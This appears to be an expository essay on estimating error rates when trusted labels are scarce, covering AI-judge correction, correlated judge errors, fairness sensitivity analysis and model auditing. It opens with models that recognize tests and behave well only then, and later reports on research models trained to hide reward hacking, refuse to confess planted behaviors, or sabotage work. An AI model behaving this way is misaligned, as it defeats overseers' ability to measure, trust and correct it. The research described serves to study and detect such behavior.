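If a model misbehaves 5% of the time (m), but recognizes 80% of tests (r) and behaves well in those, the tests show a rate of 1%. Running a hundred times as many tests of the same kind would estimate that 1% more precisely but would not reveal the true 5%. If the next version of the model misbehaves just as often but recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, and the developer appears to have halved the problem.

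A well-behaved model might recognize a test and still act as it would anywhere else. Scores alone can't distinguish it from a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning help somewhat, although a model could recognize a test without writing about it.

When private Medicare plans recorded more diagnoses, researchers could turn to laboratory results. For intentions there is no established equivalent of a blood test.

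### Arrests and offenses

Criminal justice has lacked a gold measure for much longer. Nobody records every offense. Police record arrests, but some offenders are never arrested, and some people are arrested for things they did not do. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate reoffending.

Surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime depend less than arrest records on where the police patrol. They can improve estimates of how much crime a region has. But they rarely link an offense to a particular defendant, and they miss crimes such as drug dealing, where nobody involved thinks of themselves as a victim.

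Records of AI misbehavior, like arrest records, depend partly on how closely someone is watching. A company that monitors its agents closely will tend to find more incidents than one that doesn't, even if the agents behave identically, just as a heavily policed neighborhood has more arrests for the same amount of crime. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would therefore penalize the companies that monitor most closely. AI misbehavior is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, which no one can do with a defendant. Repetition helps with rare behavior, but not if the model can detect that the situation is a test.

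### Is checkable work spreading?

One could hope that checkable tasks will eventually cover most of what matters, and that the skills models learn on them will carry over to the rest. Weak gold measures would then matter less. More mathematics is becoming formal, and proof checkers can also verify some properties of software. Developers can often break a vague task into parts that have tests. In Epoch's chart-making task, models became reliable enough at a narrow, well-defined job that staff began to hand it over to them.

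Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are less hopeful in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results fit such a gap, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at design and research judgment.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. METR's study found that the models' test results improved faster than their merge rates by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend either way. One of the three software projects showed the opposite pattern. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index also counts against a strong version of the claim,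 because the index has no automatic grader and many of its projects are fairly open-ended.

Percentages are an awkward way to settle the question. Once models pass nearly all the tests on a benchmark, their test score has no room to rise, so the gap between tests and human review can't grow. It might shrink even if models keep improving at open-ended work at the same rate as before.

The hopeful view is probably right that a growing share of tasks will have a good automatic check. Its claim that these tasks will cover most of what matters is less convincing, because someone still has to decide what to check. In the Yang–Mills case, five experts spent weeks deciding this for a single theorem, even though their field has unusually precise definitions. A company could use AI to write software and prove that it meets a written specification, but its customers would still have to find out whether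 the specification describes what they need.

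## What can be measured when gold labels are few or missing?

For many tasks, experts can judge a few hundred outputs well but can't judge every output. Other tasks have no gold measure, or the people who would supply it disagree. Researchers have substitutes for each situation, and these differ mainly in their assumptions about the cases nobody has checked.

### A small random sample

Suppose that a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 chatbot answers are good enough to send to customers. An AI judge (a language model that grades other models' outputs) passes 80% of them. Experts then check 400 answers chosen at random. The experts pass 61% of these and the judge passes 82%, so the judge is too generous by 21 points. The developer applies that correction to all 10,000:

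corrected mean = proxy mean on all cases + mean of (gold − proxy) in the sample

80% + (61% − 82%) = 59%

The result is slightly below the experts' 61% because the judge's own pass rates suggest that the sample was a little easier than the full set. Survey statisticians have long used this formula for averages. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They also proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid however bad the proxy is. For an average, the 95% margin of error is

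1.96 × √( variance of (proxy − gold) / n + variance of proxy / N )

where n is the number of checked cases and N the number of unchecked ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the first variance is the share of cases on which the judge and the experts disagree, minus the square of the average gap, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows.

If the judge wrongly passes 24% of the checked answers and wrongly fails 3%, the margin is 4.7 points either way. The experts' 400 verdicts alone would have given a margin of 4.8 points, so using this judge reduces it by almost nothing. A judge that disagreed with the experts on only 5% of answers, equally often in each direction, would cut the margin to 2.4 points. Getting that margin from expert verdicts alone would take about 1,600 of them. The first judge's uncorrected pass rate of 80% would have a margin of only 0.8 points,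 even though it is about 21 points too high.

The guarantee holds only if experts check a random selection of answers, rather than those that attracted complaints. The judge also must not have been trained on the same 400 cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that its errors on those cases would be unusually small, making the interval too narrow. With very few labels, the correction can do worse than using the expert labels alone, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15. This minimum is low, since the margin in the example would be about 24 points with 15 labels.

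The corrected figure estimates the pass rate the experts would have given, so it includes their mistakes. The method corrects only the average, so a hospital could use it to estimate how ill its patients are overall, but not to decide which of them should get extra care.

### Corrections for each group

Suppose 8,000 of the answers are in English and 2,000 are in Hindi, and the judge passes 80% in each language. If it overstates the pass rate by 16 points in English and 41 points in Hindi, the average overstatement across all answers is 21 points. Subtracting 21 points from both rates would give 59% for each language, but the correct rates are 64% for English and 39% for Hindi.

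Separate corrections fix this but need more labels. A random sample of 400 would include only about 80 Hindi answers, giving a margin of error of about 11 points for Hindi. Matching the precision of the overall estimate would take roughly 400 Hindi answers. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that dividing the cases this way can also make the overall estimate considerably more precise when the judge's accuracy varies between groups. This approach depends on someone choosing the right groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to reduce that dependence by correcting a judge's confidence across many groups at once, including some that nobody has named. Its guarantee covers only groups whose errors show up in the data representation it uses.

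Farahat (2026, *Who Is the Regression About?*) used a 7-billion-parameter language model to mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, and then compared pay. The model missed 55% of the remote postings, and those it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. Better-paid jobs tend to have longer postings, where a single mention of remote work is easy to overlook. The model would easily have passed the usual check, which is to read some of the postings it marked as remote, because that check leaves out the postings it missed.

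Using the model's labels, the estimated pay advantage of remote jobs was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction. Labeling ten times as many postings with the model would have made the wrong figure look more precise. Farahat corrected it by having readers check both postings labeled remote and postings labeled not remote, within groups of similar jobs and without seeing the salary. Checking the postings labeled not remote takes a lot of work because the missed remote jobs are scattered among so many others, and one reading could represent 300 postings. A developer who has experts review only the answers that an AI judge rejects, or only those it passes, also risks getting a wrong figure because the judge's errors in the other group go unchecked.

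### Corrections after optimization

The correction assumes that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same source. This is no longer true once a developer optimizes the chatbot against the judge. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 92%. Subtracting the old correction of 21 points would give an estimated true rate of 71%, an apparent gain of 12 points. But experts might pass only 55% of a new sample, because the chatbot has learned to write answers the judge overrates.

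Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of change in the data, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an estimator that stays unbiased under such changes if an assumption about the judge holds. Such assumptions are especially likely to fail under optimization, which selects for answers on which the judge errs. It is safer to draw a new random sample after each substantial round of training. At 400 checks a round, this requires far less human rating than the continuous rating that Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid, though it gives only a few points on the curve.

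### Agreement between imperfect judges

A developer who can't afford experts might ask several AI judges and trust the answers they agree on. Their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging reward models has the same limitation.

If three judges are each wrong on about 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If each judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three give wrong answers to the same 5% of questions and their other errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong 5.8% of the time. In that case, consulting two more judges removes less than half of the error.

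Real AI judges share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels. The judges were five small open models, each used with two prompts. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant winner when a proper test did not.

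The more accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, those from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models did with one another.

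Errors in the trusted labels could account for some of this correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the question right is recorded as making the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three judges each made independent mistakes on another 4% or so of questions, their recorded errors would have a correlation of about 0.44. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted some labels and found that their result for the ten weaker judges barely changed, but label errors matter much more for judges that are right over 90% of the time. Similarly, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with human labels, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

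Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Choosing a more accurate second judge can therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first's. In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.10 but had little consistent effect on how often both accepted a false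 claim.

Researchers can prove that two models share some errors without using any labels. They ask both models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In one study, such contradictions in the models' written answers revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes.

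The method can't detect the error when two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers look the same as correct ones. A model trained to be consistent will make nearly all its errors in this form. The hospital's cost model would also have passed a consistency check, since it consistently ranked patients by predicted cost.

Measures from different sources are more informative than several judges of the same kind. In the hospital audit, the illness counts came from diagnoses and billing codes. Blood tests, which don't rely on those records, supported the counts, though both measures miss people who never visit a clinic.

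### How wrong would the labels have to be?

A researcher who has no better measure can use sensitivity analysis to work out how large the label error would have to be to overturn the finding.

In the hospital audit, for example, Black patients at the cutoff for automatic identification had an average of 4.8 recorded chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. The two groups would be equally ill only if doctors had recorded White patients' conditions 79% as completely as Black patients'. Evidence on missed diagnoses suggests that Black patients' conditions are the ones recorded less completely, so the finding that Black patients were sicker at the cutoff is hard to overturn.

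Other findings are much more sensitive to label errors. Suppose a risk score for reoffending covers 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 600 in each group have no new arrest. The score flagged 120 of those 600 in group A and 180 in group B, for measured false positive rates of 20% and 30%. But some people reoffend without getting caught. If 75 of the 180 flagged people in group B did so, they were not false positives, and group B's rate falls to 105 out of 525, or 20%. Errors in under 4% of all the records would erase the disparity if they all fell among the flagged people in group B with no new arrest.

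Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automate this kind of calculation in *The Fragility of Fairness*. A researcher draws a causal diagram of how the recorded label could differ from the truth, sets a limit on how often it does, and adds any other assumptions. A program then finds the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data and the assumptions. The researcher repeats this with larger limits until the range is too wide to support a conclusion.

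One study examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use and found that each had at least one of three problems: a proxy label, missing people, or an outcome affected by the organization's own policies. For one classifier trained on census data, allowing for 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of people to be missing meant that the data could not rule out the worst possible disparity.

Some measures of fairness were much more robust than others. Comparing the share of each group that a model selects was the most robust, but it doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show whether the model selected the right people. The most fragile measures compare the outcomes of people who received the same prediction. The hospital audit's calibration test is one of these, but its conclusion is safe because the gap was large and the direction of the likely errors is known.

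Worst-case ranges can be too pessimistic, since real label errors rarely all fall where they would distort the result most. Extra assumptions narrow the range, but they can also create false confidence. When analysing data on COMPAS, a reoffending score, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that recording errors depended only on a person's race and whether they had actually reoffended. The range for one error rate then shrank to a single number without any new data. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

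### Image labels without a ground truth

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a program can find biased labels from the labels alone. The labels are outlines that annotators drew around an object in an image, such as a face or a skin lesion.

They split the images into five parts and predicted the outlines in each part with a model trained on the other four. They then counted the pixels where the model's confident predictions differed from the annotator's labels, and compared the counts between groups of images. They also recorded the direction of the differences, which shows whether annotators drew a group's outlines too large or too small.

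A test of the method used 30,000 pictures of faces, with the outlines shrunk on some of the women's pictures. The rate of suspected errors for women was 3.1% when no outlines were shrunk, 9.3% when a quarter were, and 15.0% when half were. The rate for men stayed around 3%. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

Ordinary accuracy checks were misleading on the same images. When Parikh and colleagues increased the share of altered outlines from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the original labels.

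The method works because most of the labels are right, so a model trained on them can recognize the exceptions. When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the warning became weaker because the model had begun to learn that small outlines were correct for women. Parikh and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of auditing without ground truth. The method would have failed for the same reason in the hospital, where Black patients normally had lower bills at a given level of illness.

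Auditors can also mistake difficulty for bias. In one collection of skin images, the rate of suspected errors was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. Annotators may have been less careful with darker skin, or lesion edges may be harder to see on it.

### Models with planted behavior

There is no gold measure for a model's intentions, but researchers can create one by training a model to have a hidden objective and then asking auditors who don't know the objective to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

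Human teams are expensive and can investigate a given model only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an AI auditor to investigate. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

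With ordinary chat access, the auditor identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts. With the best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the target model. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. An attempt counted as a success if any one of ten guesses was right, which is more generous than a real audit, where false alarms cause problems.

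A smaller test did include harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The auditor, working with an automated agent, classified all five correctly. The agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide its sabotage, so the result shows that the audit works in an easy case.

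Experiments with planted faults resemble those with gold reward models. The researchers created the right answer, so they can measure success precisely. But the results may not carry over to faults that nobody planted, and it is unclear whether those would be easier or harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behavior and found that the training left unusually strong traces inside them, which suggests that real faults would be harder to find. But *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that such training can also damage a model's general abilities, and that one tool for reading a model's internal states worked better on the less damaged models.

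Wang, Bau and Wallace also applied the method to health care by training models with planted biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Because the biases were planted, an auditor doesn't need illness counts to know they are there. Researchers can use these models to test whether an auditing tool finds this kind of bias, but not to measure how common such biases are in the models that hospitals use.

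### Questions that experts can settle

Another approach is to let only weaker judges supervise the model on questions that experts can answer, then have experts grade the results. One version is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the nonexperts who supervise it and that of the experts who grade it. In weak-to-strong training, the weaker judge is a smaller model whose labels train a larger one. Gorbett and colleagues list both among the methods that rely on a check staying informative when the model is wrong.

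Wen and colleagues used much the same design in their experiments, checking hurried evaluators' verdicts against known answers. This design can detect label error because the experts' answers don't come from the judges whose labels trained the model.

Researchers often report weak-to-strong results as the share of the gap that the larger model closes. Suppose the small model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the large model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. If the large model reaches 72% when trained on the small model's labels, it has closed 60% of the gap, and the remaining 40% is the loss from weak supervision on these questions.

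The weakness of this approach is that it requires questions experts can settle, which are never the ones for which people most need help with supervision. A method that works when students supervise a model on exam questions may fail when experts supervise a model on unsolved problems, particularly if the harder problems leave more room for persuasive wrong answers. Researchers can test for this by making the questions gradually harder and checking whether the gap widens, but only as long as experts can still answer them.

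### Raters who disagree for good reasons

All of these methods assume that each case has one right answer, even if nobody has recorded it, but some cases have more than one. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on its readers' culture, and whether a long answer is helpful can depend on how much the user already knows.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why raters give different answers. Raters may interpret the case differently, make careless mistakes, or think two answers are reasonable and have to pick one. Taking the majority vote as the gold label treats all three the same way.

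Suppose 30% of raters find a comment clearly toxic, 30% find it clearly harmless, and 40% think either label is reasonable. If the undecided raters choose "toxic" one time in ten, 34% of all raters will choose it and the gold label will be "not toxic". An AI judge whose assessments split in the same proportions, but which chooses "toxic" in nine of ten undecided cases, will choose it 66% of the time. It will appear to be wrong, although it differs from the raters only in how it chooses when either label is reasonable.

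Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, 70% of raters would select "toxic" and 70% would select "not toxic". A company that wants to remove any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic would remove this one based on these answers, but would have left it up based on the majority vote.

The choice of method can change which AI judge looks best. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, in which the usual approach sometimes picked a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen with these fuller ratings.

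The same problem affects the corrected pass rate of 59%. Suppose the experts would definitely pass 52% of the 400 checked answers, definitely fail 33%, and accept either verdict for the other 15%. The correction then gives 50% if the developer counts only the definite passes and 65% if it counts every answer that could reasonably pass. Reporting both figures is more honest than choosing one, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow the gap between them.

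More complete ratings don't determine whose judgment should count. If doctors and patients disagree about whether an answer is helpful, a developer can measure each group's judgments separately, but deciding how much weight to give each group means deciding what the chatbot is for.

### Which error can each method find?

Experiments with planted behavior or weaker judges test a supervision or auditing method on cases where the answer is known. The other methods apply directly to a system in use, but only some of them can find label error (a bad training label) as well as learning error (a model that predicts its label badly).

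| Method | Can it find label error? | Can it find learning error? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of gold labels | Yes, unless the gold measure shares it | Yes |
| Several AI judges trained on similar labels | No | Only where the judges err differently |
| A measure from a different source | Yes, where its flaws differ | Yes, where its flaws differ |
| Checks for contradictions | Only if it causes contradictions | Only if it causes contradictions |
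| Sensitivity analysis | No, but it shows how much would matter | No |
| Looking for exceptions in the labels | Only if most labels are right | Not reliably |
| Asking raters for every reasonable answer | The part that comes from forcing a choice | No |

A developer can measure the total error with a gold sample, but needs the training labels for the same cases to divide it into learning error and label error. Suppose the AI judge in the first example learned from ordinary raters, who pass 79% of the 400 checked answers. Of the 21 points by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the experts', 3 are learning error and 18 are label error. Training the judge on more of the same ratings could remove only the learning error.

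A small number of gold labels can be enough to find a serious label error. If the number of chronic conditions had a standard deviation of 2.5 among patients near the hospital's cutoff, careful examinations of about 100 Black and 100 White patients, chosen at random from those near the cutoff, would have had an 80% chance of revealing an average gap of one condition between the two groups.
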